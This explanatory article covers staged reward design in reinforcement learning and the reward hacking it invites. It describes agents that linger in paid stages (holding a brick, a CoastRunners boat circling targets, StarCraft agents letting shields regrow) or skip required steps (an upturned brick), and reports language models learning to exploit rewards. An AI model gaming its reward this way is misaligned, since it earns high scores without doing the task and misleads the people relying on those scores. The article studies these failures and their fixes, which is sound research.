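# Agents that linger in or skip subtasks when rewards are paid by stage

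## How rewards are paid in stages, and the two ways this fails

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error from numerical rewards. Many of the tasks people want to teach this way are long, such as assembling an object or working through a multi-page web form, and a single reward at the end gives the program little to learn from. Designers therefore often divide the task into ordered subtasks, or stages, and base the reward on which stage the program has reached.

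A staged reward of this kind can make a long task learnable, but it can also fail in two characteristic ways. The program lingers when it stays in an intermediate stage, or keeps returning to it, because that earns more reward than finishing. It skips when it gets the reward for a later stage, or for the whole task, without doing a required earlier step. Both are forms of reward hacking, which means earning high reward without achieving what the designer meant to encourage.

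### Learning from reward

Researchers call the learner an agent. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward. An episode is one attempt at the task. It ends when time runs out or when the agent reaches a terminal state, after which the agent receives no more reward.

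What training tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over the episode. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from time t onward as

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A discount factor below 1 makes a late reward worth less than an early one. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to an agent that needs 17, which gives a mild incentive to hurry. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. The word implies no approval, since it refers to the reward as the designer wrote it and not to what the designer had in mind.

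In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), a simulated robot arm must reach for a brick on a table, grasp it and stack it on a second brick. The obvious reward is 1 when the first brick sits on the second and 0 otherwise. An untrained arm moves more or less at random, so to earn anything it must reach, grasp and stack by accident, in that order. If each of these happened by chance once in a hundred tries, the arm would stack the bricks about once in a million episodes. All the rest would return zero, so the reward would not distinguish better failed attempts from worse ones. In the simulation, an arm given only this final reward never learned the full task.

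Better methods have not removed the difficulty. In *RoboStep*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on 75 manipulation tasks and found an average success rate of 8.8% with a reward only at the end, against 67.0% with the benchmarks' own, more detailed rewards. Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by writing text and calling software tools, face the same problem. A common way to train them is to run a group of attempts at one task and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. As *Tev* (2026) points out, this is 44% for p = 5% and 16 attempts, and the agent learns nothing from such a group because all the scores are equal. In one case in that paper, all 192 attempts scored zero. A score for partial progress restored the training signal by ranking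 the failures by how much of the work each had completed.

### Three ways to pay for a stage

The simplest way to reward the arm for partial progress is a per-step stage reward, which the agent receives at every step it spends in a stage and which is usually larger in later stages. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) uses as a baseline a reward equal to the stage number, so an arm in stage 2 receives 2 at each step for as long as it stays there. ManiSkill's benchmark code for the same kind of stacking task (*Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube*) works similarly. An arm holding the cube receives 4 per step plus an amount for bringing it closer to its target. The base rises to 6 once the cube is on top of the other one, and the reward for success is 8. Rewards like these are easy to write because the program can compute them from the current state alone, without a record of what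 the arm did earlier.

An agent receives a stage-entry bonus when it enters a stage, and the bonus's effect depends largely on whether the agent can earn it again. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an agent that learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft. It received a reward of +1 for each of 12 items along the way, from a log to the diamond itself, but only once per item in each episode. The player needs several of some items, though, and a one-time reward gives no credit for the second log. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) describes a bonus that addresses this by rewarding every needed item until the agent has the required number. Without any limit, the brick arm would earn the bonus each time it picked up the brick, even if it had just put it down.

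The remaining option is to score how far the task has progressed and reward the change in that score. In a standard form, the reward is γ times the progress after the step, minus the progress before it. Lifting the brick raises the score and earns a reward, dropping it brings a penalty of about the same size, and holding it still earns zero or a slightly negative reward. Potential-based shaping is the version of this idea that has a mathematical guarantee under stated conditions.

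Working systems often mix these forms. Zhang and colleagues reward the change in progress within the current stage of the task and add a one-time bonus when the robot moves on to the next. They also give a reward at every time step for conditions the robot must maintain, such as a firm grasp. A design that its makers call progress-based may thus contain a stage reward given at every time step, which readers can detect only by reading the formula.

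### Who sets the stages

Paying rewards by stage requires a stage indicator, which is a test for which stage the agent is in. A programmer can write one by hand if the relevant quantities are available. For the brick, an adequate test of grasping is whether the brick is at least 3 cm above the table. For opening a cabinet door, Mu and colleagues needed only two yes-or-no functions, one for whether the robot had grasped the handle and one for whether the door was open enough. These replaced a hand-written reward of more than 100 lines of code. Their method then trains a classifier for each stage to provide finer rewards between one stage and the next.

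A simulator provides the exact position of every object. A physical robot relies on cameras, and it is much harder to write a reward rule over pixels or the folds of a cloth. A reward model, which is a learned function that assigns rewards to states, images or text, can replace the handwritten rule. *SARM* (2025) describes one that learns from recordings with labelled subtasks. It predicts the stage, then the progress within that stage as a number from 0 to 1. Its stage classifier needed new labels for each new task. Its successor, described in *SARM2* (2026), instead recognises 21 kinds of movement that recur across tasks, which it learned from 200 hours of robot data. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also combines a trained stage classifier with an estimate of progress inside the stage. Its model gives a per-step stage reward of k/K in stage k of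 K, using the classifier to identify the stage.

General-purpose models can also do the job. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a large model (GPT-5.5) divides the task into steps and writes the reward code, and a smaller vision-language model, which takes both images and text, decides from camera images whether the robot has completed the current step. *Grana* (2026) presents a vision-language reward model that reads plain-language descriptions of the subtasks, picks the one still unfinished and scores progress on it. For tool-using language agents, *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives each stage of a workflow +1 if the conditions required at its end are met, and −1 otherwise. Code checks the conditions that are precise enough, and a language model judges the rest.

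The errors in a stage indicator depend on who or what sets the stages. For example, a programmer may test the wrong quantity, and a learned model may wrongly detect a grasp.

### Lingering and skipping

Suppose the arm earns 2 for every step in which it holds the brick, and earns 10 for stacking the brick, which ends the episode. An episode lasts at most 150 steps, and the arm grasps the brick at step 20. If it spends ten more steps stacking, it earns 20 for holding and 10 for the stack, a total of 30. If it holds the brick until time runs out, it earns 260. An arm that keeps holding the brick to collect this reward is lingering. An arm that repeatedly puts the brick down and picks it up again to earn a bonus for entering the holding stage is also lingering, even though it doesn't stay in one stage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models by reinforcement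 learning, warns of a similar problem in web agents, where an agent rewarded separately for each form field learns to fill in fields over and over without completing the task.

An agent that skips a subtask does get the later reward, because the test for that reward is flawed. If the program judges lifting by the height of the brick's underside, the arm can pass the test by turning the brick over, which puts the underside on top, without ever grasping it. Popov and colleagues encountered both this and a reluctance to stack while designing their reward. A larger reward for stacking addresses the reluctance to stack, and a better test of grasping addresses the skipping, but neither repair fixes the other failure.

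### Incomplete learning and legitimate shortcuts

An arm that holds the brick and never stacks it may be lingering, or it may not have learned to stack yet. Comparing the returns from holding and finishing, under the reward as written, shows which. In the example above, holding earns 260 and finishing earns 30, so the arm is doing what the reward favours. If the reward for stacking were raised to 1,000, the same behaviour would be a sign of incomplete learning. A less clear case is an arm that drops the brick most times it tries to stack. Trying currently earns this arm less on average than holding, even though a skilled arm would earn far more by finishing. This still counts as incomplete learning, because practice could fix it.

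Early-stage rewards can also slow learning without making it optimal to stop. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) reports that in a four-stage task, the rewards from earlier stages grew large enough to dominate the policy updates. The paper discusses an existing remedy that fixes a completed stage's reward at its maximum, so that the robot loses no reward by moving on, but training was still prone to getting stuck.

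When Zhang and colleagues replaced the end-only reward with sparse rewards for each subtask, average success over the 75 tasks rose only from 8.8% to 11.8%. On the six tasks with cloth, fluids and other soft materials, it fell from 37.2% to 7.3%. The agents may never have discovered the later subtasks, or the early rewards may have drawn them away from the goal. Success rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations; that would require the returns and recordings of what the robots did.

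Skipping can also be confused with a legitimate shortcut, in which an agent leaves out a step that the designer never required. It is sometimes hard to tell whether a step was required. *RDA* (2026) describes an AI system that writes subtasks and rewards for simulated robots. In one case, the instruction was to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. The system's list of subtasks included placing both hands on the rear face of the box. The robot pushed with its torso and forearms instead, and the system diagnosed a failure in which the reward for forward motion had outweighed the reward for hand contact. The robot did skip a step on the list, but the original instruction asks for contact without mentioning hands, so this was arguably a legitimate shortcut.

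Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, put the upturned brick at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions. At the other end is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played to the surprise of human experts and which helped it win. They say there is no objective way to draw the line between them. That seems right for unexpected solutions in general, but the designer of a staged task can do somewhat better by writing down beforehand which steps are required for their own sake and which are only there to help the agent learn.

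### More training can strengthen the failure

Incomplete learning usually calls for more training or better exploration, but these may make lingering and skipping worse, because either behavior can be optimal under the reward as written. The arm that earns 260 by holding the brick has found the better policy by that measure, and a perfect algorithm would find it every time. Discounting can make skipping more attractive, since a route that leaves out a step tends to reach the final reward sooner. Krakovna and colleagues conclude more generally that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss.

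Experimental evidence supports this, although it concerns faulty rewards in general rather than staged ones. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports that in an Atari game with a deliberately misspecified reward, the written reward and the true one rose together at first, but further training lowered the true one, so a designer who checked only the early results would have missed the problem.

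An agent has to come across the loophole before it can learn to exploit it, so further training does not always lead to exploitation. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested language models on a reward that they could exploit without solving the task. Of eight models trained directly, only two learned to do so. After preliminary fine-tuning primed them to exploit the reward, most models went from almost no exploitation to regular exploitation within 100 training steps, and two ended above 96%. Llama3.1-8B, primed the same way, stayed near zero throughout.

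## Lingering in a stage that pays at every step

The earlier example, in which the arm holds its brick until time runs out, did not include discounting. Discounting keeps the return finite even in an episode that never ends, which makes it easy to work out when staying in a stage gives a higher return than finishing the task.

### What holding and finishing are worth

A reward of r at every step for ever has a discounted value of

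r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a reward of r at every step forever has a discounted total of 100r. An arm that earns 0.25 per step while it holds a brick can therefore collect 25 by never letting go. If stacking the brick ends the episode and earns a single reward of 1, finishing is worth at most 1. Holding yields more, even though the stacking reward is four times the per-step holding reward, because the arm receives the stacking reward only once.

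To reverse this, the designer can raise the final reward. If the arm keeps earning 0.25 per step until it stacks, the final reward has to exceed 25, however long the stacking takes. If stacking takes ten steps without reward, the final reward is discounted to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of its full value when the arm starts, so it has to exceed 27.6. Lowering the discount factor is less dependable because it reduces the value of the delayed final reward as well as the value of holding. With a final reward of 1 and ten steps without reward, no discount factor makes finishing better than holding.

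The designer can also let the episode continue after success, so that a stacked brick earns a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The total discounted reward is then 100, against 25 for holding the brick, so a skilled arm should stack. An unskilled arm may still do better by holding. If it succeeds with probability p, needs ten steps without reward and gets nothing after a failure, an attempt is worth p × 0.99¹⁰ × 100, or about 90p. This exceeds 25 only if p is above about 28%. Below that threshold, the arm holds because it hasn't finished learning to stack, but the rewards give an arm that fails nine times in ten little incentive to practise.

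The 28% threshold depends on how bad failure is. If the arm can pick a dropped brick back up within 20 steps, the threshold falls to about 9%. A time limit can raise the threshold. With 12 steps left, holding earns about 3 and even a stack that is sure to succeed earns only about 2, so an arm still holding the brick at that point should keep holding it.

### The brick-stacking experiments

Popov and colleagues also used a reward that continued at each step. Their arm received 0.125 when its fingers were around the first brick, 0.25 when it had lifted that brick, and 1 when the bricks were stacked. Two further components varied smoothly with distance, one rising from 0 to 0.125 as the fingers approached the brick and the other from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carried the brick towards its place on the second one. Policies that stacked reliably had returns above 100 in episodes of 150 steps, so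 the arm must have kept receiving the stacking reward while the bricks stayed stacked.

The team combined these components into four reward designs and trained ten agents on each. They then repeated the training, starting some episodes with the brick already in the gripper.

| Reward design | Both bricks on the table at the start | Some episodes start with the brick in the gripper |
|---|---|---|
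| Stacking only | Learned nothing | Learned nothing |
| Grasping and stacking | Learned to grasp, very slowly | Some agents learned the full task |
| Reaching, grasping and stacking | Learned to grasp much sooner, but got no further | Results improved |
| All of these plus the distance components | Learned the full task | Learned the full task faster and more reliably |

The agents that stopped at grasping probably did so mainly because they seldom came across a successful stack, rather than to keep collecting the grasping reward. Without discounting, an arm that grasps at step 20 and holds until step 150 earns about 33 from the grasping reward, while one that has stacked by step 30 earns about 120, so the reward favoured finishing. Starting some episodes with the brick in the gripper changed none of the rewards, yet it let some agents learn the full task with only the grasping and stacking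 reward components.

The reluctance to stack that Popov and colleagues saw with earlier versions of the reward does look like lingering. They explain that the agent would stop receiving the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward. This short gap should not keep an arm that stacks reliably from stacking, given how much it earns afterwards, but it can keep an arm below the 28% threshold from doing so. Besides this and the upturned brick, they list a third failure, in which the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grip unsuitable for stacking. All three are incidents from the design process, illustrated in a video, so they show that the failures happen but not how often.

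The distance component for carrying the brick helps with the gap because the arm's reward rises as it approaches the second brick, but it also increases the reward for hovering there. At γ = 0.99, hovering just above the second brick for nearly 0.5 per step is worth nearly 50, about half the value of a finished stack. If a failed attempt earns nothing, the last movement is worth making only if it succeeds more than about half the time. The trained arms succeeded far more often than that, stacking the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

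The team also found a way to train without stage rewards. They ran a controller that could already do the task for a random number of steps, then let the learning agent take over, so some episodes began one or two movements from success. This way, all the agents learned to stack from the final reward alone within 1 million steps. Agents that started from the table and received the full set of stage rewards took up to 10 million. An agent that gets no reward for holding an object has no reason to linger at that stage, but the method needs a demonstrator or an existing policy that can complete the task.

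### Survival bias in rewards learned from demonstrations

Designers who struggle to write a reward can learn one from expert demonstrations. This does not remove the problem, because a learned reward can also be positive at every step. The best-studied case is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's. The discriminator's output D is the estimated probability that an action in a given state came from the expert, and the agent's reward increases with D.

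Programmers commonly turn D into a reward with either −log(1 − D), which is always positive, or log D, which is always negative. Both rise with D, so they rank individual actions in the same order, but they create different incentives about episode length. Most implementations give the agent zero reward once it reaches a terminal state, so an agent that earns a positive reward at every step gives up further reward by ending the episode. The resulting tendency to prolong episodes is called survival bias.

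Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, illustrate it with a task of three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and on to the goal. The agent can instead go to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and only then to the goal. Let a be the reward for moving from the start to the middle, and b the reward for moving from the middle to the goal. The backward move never appears in the demonstration, so its reward is close to zero. The two returns are

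direct route: a + γb

detour: a + γ·0 + γ²a + γ³b

The direct route wins only if

a < [(1 − γ²) / γ] · b

At γ = 0.99 the factor in brackets is about 0.02, so a must be less than about 2% of b. Suppose the agent currently takes the detour. Moving from the start to the middle makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so the discriminator's output D is 1/2. Moving to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3. The formula −log(1 − D) then gives a ≈ 0.3 and b ≈ 0.477. These are base-10 logarithms, but the base doesn't affect the ratio of a to b, which is 63%, far above the 2% limit. The direct route returns 0.77 and the detour 1.06. With these rewards the expert's route has the higher return only if γ is below about 0.73, and values above 0.9 are usual.

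The discriminator keeps learning, so if the agent looped forever and never reached the goal, the final move would become a clear sign of the expert and its reward would rise. But looping forever is worth about 15 on the same scale, and a single final reward reaches 15 only if the discriminator assigns a probability below one in 10¹⁵ that the move was the agent's. Implementations usually cap the reward to keep training stable.

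The argument extends to longer tasks. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, imagine a perfect discriminator that gives R for every expert action and 0 for any other. An agent can copy the expert until one step before the goal and then alternate between a wrong action and a right one. Valued from that point, finishing earns R and looping earns

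γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR / (1 − γ²)

Looping is at least as good as finishing whenever γ ≥ 1 − γ², which holds for any discount factor γ of about 0.618 or higher. At γ = 0.99, looping is worth about 50 times as much as finishing. The length of the expert's path does not affect this comparison, so a better demonstration of the same kind would not help.

Experiments support this. Jena and colleagues trained agents on five small grid worlds where the task was to reach a goal or open a door. With the positive reward, agents succeeded in 3% of trials in an empty room and in no trials in the other worlds, and their episodes ran to the time limit. Kostrikov and colleagues used 600 human demonstrations to train a simulated robot arm to reach for a block or push one block next to another. With the positive reward and the usual zero at the end, the arm failed completely.

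People who give rewards by hand create the same bias. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that 45 of 46 trainers in earlier experiments had given more positive reward than negative, even when the agent was performing badly. They used models of the rewards that 19 of these trainers had given in a task where a car must climb out of a valley, and trained new agents on the models with different discount factors. With γ = 0.99, agents under 18 of the 19 models performed as badly as the task allowed. With γ = 1, agents under all 19 did, although they collected more predicted human reward than agents that reached the top. The agents did best with low discount factors. Human trainers tend to reward each correct move as it happens, so an agent that looks only one step ahead can still learn from them, but a low discount factor would not suit the brick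 arm, which earns nothing for ten steps.

A robot rewarded for resembling a successful recording can also linger. *Dejavu* (2025) describes a reward based on how closely the current camera view matches a frame retrieved from past experience. An agent can exploit this by finding a similar-looking pose and "vibrating in place". *Dejavu* instead rewards only movement closer to the next frame and adds terms that discourage idling and long episodes.

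### Ending early to escape a negative reward

Making the per-step reward negative reverses the incentive. At γ = 0.99, a reward of −1 per step forever has a discounted return of −100, while ending the episode brings zero from then on, so the agent gains by reaching any terminal state quickly. If the only terminal state is the goal, the penalty usefully pushes the agent to finish the task sooner. If the agent can also end the episode by falling over, breaking something or opening the wrong door, it may do that instead.

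Jena and colleagues used a grid world in which the agent had to open the red door out of four, but opening any door ended the episode. They replaced the discriminator with a constant output, so that every step earned the same negative reward and the demonstrations had no influence. The agent went to the nearest door, which was red about a quarter of the time. In another grid world, the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ended the episode even if the red one was still closed. A negative reward there encourages the agent to skip the red door, since going straight to the blue one ends the episode sooner.

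A reward that can take either sign may have the same effect early in training. Kostrikov and colleagues cite log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above one half and negative when it is below. The discriminator can easily tell an untrained agent's actions from the expert's, so nearly all the agent's rewards are negative. The agent then often learns to end episodes early before it has learned to imitate anything.

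### When the bias suits the task

These biases can be hard to notice because they sometimes produce the right behaviour. In Hopper, a standard simulation, a one-legged robot must hop forward, and the episode ends if it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a Hopper agent with the discriminator fixed at 0.5, which gives a constant positive reward and no information about the expert. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score, better than an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly. In Jena and colleagues' empty room, a constant negative reward alone produced a 100% success rate.

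A good score may therefore depend on the sign of the reward more than on what the agent learned from the demonstrations. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tests designed to separate these effects. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a terminal state. Every step earns +1 in the first test and −1 in the second, so the best policy is to keep moving in the first and terminate in the second. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first test and did worse than random in the second. A third implementation failed in the first test and succeeded in the second. A comparison on only one of these tests would have made what was mainly a difference in reward sign look like a large difference in quality.

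Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) found the same effect at scale. For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, they trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, in five of which better behaviour meant longer episodes. When terminal states carried no reward, the positive reward formula did much better than the alternatives in tasks with episodes of variable length. They conclude that the sign of the reward drove much of the learning in those tasks.

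### Giving the end of the episode a value

Both biases arise because the end of an episode is worth zero, which is a poor outcome for an agent used to positive rewards and a good one for an agent used to negative rewards. Kostrikov and colleagues' repair is to learn what the end is worth. When an episode finishes, their algorithm adds an artificial state, called an absorbing state, in which the agent stays from then on. It does this for the expert's demonstrations as well as for the agent's attempts, so the discriminator can learn whether reaching the end is something the expert does. The value of the last real step becomes

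r(last step) + γ·r(end) + γ²·r(end) + …

where r(end) is the learned reward for the absorbing state. If r(end) is 0.3 and γ is 0.99, arriving there adds about 30 to the return, much as a stacked brick that earns 1 at every step is worth 100. The agent no longer gives up all future reward by finishing. In a task such as Hopper, where a good demonstration does not end in a fall, the discriminator can learn a low value for the end instead.

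With this change, the robot arm that had failed on the block tasks quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues also found that the absorbing state was crucial in tasks whose episodes vary in length, and that adding it removed the positive formula's advantage.

Jena and colleagues propose a simpler repair, which keeps the zero at the end and uses log D − log(1 − D) as the reward. They call this a neutral reward because it can be positive or negative. If a perfect discriminator gives R for an expert action and −R for any other, each wrong action in a loop cancels the gain from a right one. From one step before the goal, finishing earns R, while looping earns −R + γR − γ²R + …, which is −R / (1 + γ), so finishing is better at every discount factor. Ending early with a wrong action is also worse than following the expert, because the last step earns −R instead of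 R.

They compared the rewards on their five grid worlds, with 20 trials for each of three training runs. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent completed the task.

| Task | What else can end the episode | Positive reward | Negative reward | Learned reward for the end | Neutral reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross an empty room | Nothing | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fetch a key and unlock a door | Nothing | 0% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
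| Open the red door out of four | Opening another door | 0% | 93% | 26% | 97% |
| Open the red door, then the blue one | Opening the blue door first | 0% | 83% | 70% | 91% |
| Reach a goal while avoiding lava | Touching the lava | 0% | 85% | 76% | 97% |

The positive reward clearly failed, but the neutral reward's lead over the negative one is small given that there were only three training runs. The learned reward for the end did worst where the agent could end the episode in the wrong way, and its design may explain this. Kostrikov and colleagues' absorbing state has a marker that the episode is over and sets everything else to zero, so the right door and the wrong door lead to the same state with the same learned value. If most of the return comes from that state, the agent gains little by choosing the right door. Jena and colleagues also used their own version of the algorithm with a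 different, slower learning method, which may account for some of the poor result.

The neutral reward also has limits. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, tested eight reward formulas on six simulated movement tasks. On three walking and hopping tasks, agents trained with the neutral reward scored about 0% to 1% of the expert's level, while those trained with the positive formula matched the expert. This fits Kostrikov and colleagues' point about early training. The proof for the neutral reward assumes that the agent can already collect R by acting like the expert, but a robot that can barely stand collects mostly penalties, and it can end them by falling over.

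Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than researchers had thought and that the opposite bias is much more common. The choice of tasks weakens this conclusion. In walking and hopping, the robot mostly has to stay in the episode, so a bias towards survival helps. On HalfCheetah, a running task with episodes of fixed length, all eight formulas matched the expert. A staged task such as stacking, which the robot should finish, is more like the grid worlds than like these tasks.

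Orsini and colleagues' results suggest combining the repairs. With the absorbing state in place, the formula that Jena and colleagues call neutral did best in every task when the demonstrations came from a trained agent, but the positive formula did best when they came from humans.

A designer can also remove the agent's control over episode length. The developers of imitation, an open-source library of these algorithms, recommend fixed-length episodes, and their software by default blocks GAIL from training on episodes of varying length. They argue that learning a value for the end of an episode corrects the bias but still lets the algorithm use information in the termination rule, which a programmer wrote with the task in mind. In some common benchmarks, an algorithm can solve the task by learning only whether the reward should be positive or negative.

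Knox and Stone tried something similar with human trainers. When the agent reached the goal, it returned to the start and continued to receive rewards, so finishing no longer ended them. Agents then performed well at every discount factor tested below 1, including 0.99. This result relied on an agent that could find a nearly optimal policy for an entire small grid. Agents that mainly updated their estimates for nearby states, as many practical algorithms do, still had trouble with trainers' generally positive rewards.

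## Repeating an early stage to be paid again

A bonus for entering a stage gives the agent nothing for staying there, but without a limit the agent can earn it again by leaving and returning. A robot arm that does this has to undo its progress before it can earn each new bonus, unlike one that simply holds its brick.

### What a loop is worth

Suppose the arm needs one step to drop the brick and one to pick it up, and each pick-up earns 1. Counted from a pick-up, repeating this for ever has a discounted value of

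1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.99, the discounted return from repeating the stage is about 50, the same as from a stage reward of 0.5 at every step. The final reward of 10 for stacking the brick is smaller, even if the arm could stack it immediately.

The length of the loop matters as much as the size of the bonus. A bonus of b every k steps is worth b / (1 − γᵏ), so with γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 is worth about 10.5 if the loop takes 10 steps and only 5.5 if it takes 20. To judge whether a bonus of 1 is safely small next to a final reward of 10, a designer needs to know how soon the agent can earn the bonus again.

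Without discounting or a time limit, no final reward is large enough to stop the agent from looping, because it can always gain by repeating the early stage once more before it finishes. With a time limit, an agent that knows how many steps remain earns the most by looping until it has just enough time to finish, so that it collects both the repeated stage rewards and the final reward. Its success rate would look perfect even though it spent most of the episode dropping the brick.

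An agent can earn the bonus again only if something makes it available again. The agent may undo its own progress, as the arm does, or the environment may restore the source of the reward, as when a game puts back a target the player has knocked over.

### The bicycle and the soccer player

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning rewards on the half of each circle that approached the goal and returning without penalty on the other half. They later solved the combined task of balancing and reaching the goal.

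*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, illustrates the problem with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last. The agent loses 1 for each move between positions and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move to the right. A move to the right now earns 2 and a move back still loses 1, so moving back and forth gains 1 every two moves. Without discounting, an agent that keeps doing this eventually earns more than it would from any journey to the goal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, however, moving back and forth forever is worth about 51 and going straight to the goal about 103, so the bonus does no harm.

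The designer can remove the gain from looping by subtracting 3 for each move to the left. In *Shaping*, another university lecture, Parr (2024) says that in tasks without discounting, the added rewards around any closed loop should sum to zero. Potential-based shaping, the subject of the 1999 paper, extends this to discounted tasks.

Randløv and Alstrøm attribute the bicycle's circling to the lack of a penalty for driving away from the goal. In Parr's version of the story, the agent also receives a reward for balancing. It lingers in the same way as an arm holding a brick, and it may ride in circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. The two versions need different fixes, because a penalty for driving away would not remove the reward for staying upright.

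Ng, Harada and Russell also discuss a soccer-playing robot that received a reward for touching the ball. In Parr's account, the agent "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly without trying to score. This is close to the two-step loop above, since the robot can break contact and touch the ball again almost at once. The account includes no reward sizes or training details, so it illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how easily the behaviour arises.

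A scoring scheme from the same period prevents this kind of trade. In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) evolved programs for a simulated soccer team and scored each game on six achievements, from getting near the ball to winning. Each achievement counted for more than all the lesser ones combined. Kicking the ball counted in hundredths of a point, goals in whole points and wins in tens. The kicking score also had a ceiling. Without a ceiling or discounting, players could keep earning hundredths of a point for kicks until the total outweighed a goal. Once a team could score goals, the lesser credits had no appreciable effect on its evolution.

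### Game scores and battle damage

Researchers often use a video game's score as the reward for an agent. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained this way on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, and the targets reappear after a time. The agent circled in a lagoon with three targets, timing its turns to hit each one as it reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average about 20% more than human players.

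That figure alone is weak evidence, since people playing a racing game usually try to win the race. But OpenAI also reports that the agent scored more than it could have by completing the course normally. Circling was therefore the better strategy under the reward as written and was not a sign of incomplete learning. Krakovna and colleagues accordingly treat the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy.

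The layout of the course also mattered. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising results from AI research, argues that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the course had no lagoon or the targets were elsewhere. OpenAI reported no fix for this game, but suggested having agents learn from demonstrations, human feedback or experience of many similar games.

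In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a widely used benchmark, a team of agents fights units that the game controls. *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023) describes the standard reward, in which the agents earn 1 for each point of health or shield they remove from an enemy, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. The benchmark then scales these amounts so that the total should be at most 20. Some enemies have shields that grow back after a period without damage, so the agents can earn the reward for removing the same shield more than once.

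Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to exploit this. When they could have killed an enemy, they let its shield recover and then damaged it again. In a battle against five enemies, each with 100 points of health and 50 of shield, agents can earn at most 1,000 before scaling if shields don't regenerate, made up of 750 for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for winning. Draining one regrown shield earns another 50, five times the bonus for a kill, and doing so four times earns as much as the bonus for winning. The agents may still win if they kill the enemies before time runs out, so a scaled return above 20 would be a more reliable sign of the loop than the win rate.

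Dharna and colleagues report that the designers patched this exploit, but do not describe the patch. The patch may not have removed the repeatable reward altogether, because Michalski and colleagues, writing several years after the benchmark appeared, note that regeneration can still push returns above 20. Designers could remove it by subtracting from the reward any points the enemies regain, or by no longer rewarding damage. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a setting in which agents receive a reward only at the end of the battle or for events such as the death of a unit. Each enemy can die only once, so agents gain no reward from repeating the shield loop, but they also receive much less guidance.

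NetHack is harder to interpret. In this dungeon game, the player must descend through about 50 levels, fetch an amulet and return to the surface. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) presents a research version whose standard reward is the increase in score at each step. Early in the game, points come mostly from killing monsters and descending to new levels. New monsters keep appearing, so an agent can keep earning points without descending.

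Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents in the 2021 NetHack Challenge learned to "camp" on early levels and kill monsters there. The organisers' report, *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), confirms that some entries stayed near the top of the dungeon but gives reason to doubt that they learned to do so. It describes the restriction as intentional, and hand-written programs took the top three places overall. The best entry that used a neural network showed signs of keeping to the first level, but it used learning only for fighting. Its developers had programmed the exploration by hand, so their code, rather than the training, probably kept it on the first level.

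The competition ranked entries first by number of ascensions and then by median score over thousands of games with different characters. Nobody ascended, so the median score decided the ranking. Staying on the first level protected weak characters from dangerous monsters, but characters who do not explore tend to run out of food. Human games that end in ascension average 6.98 million points, more than a thousand times the winning program's median of 5,300, so staying on the first level made sense only for programs that could not come close to finishing. These programs are more like the unskilled arm that keeps holding its brick than like the CoastRunners boat.

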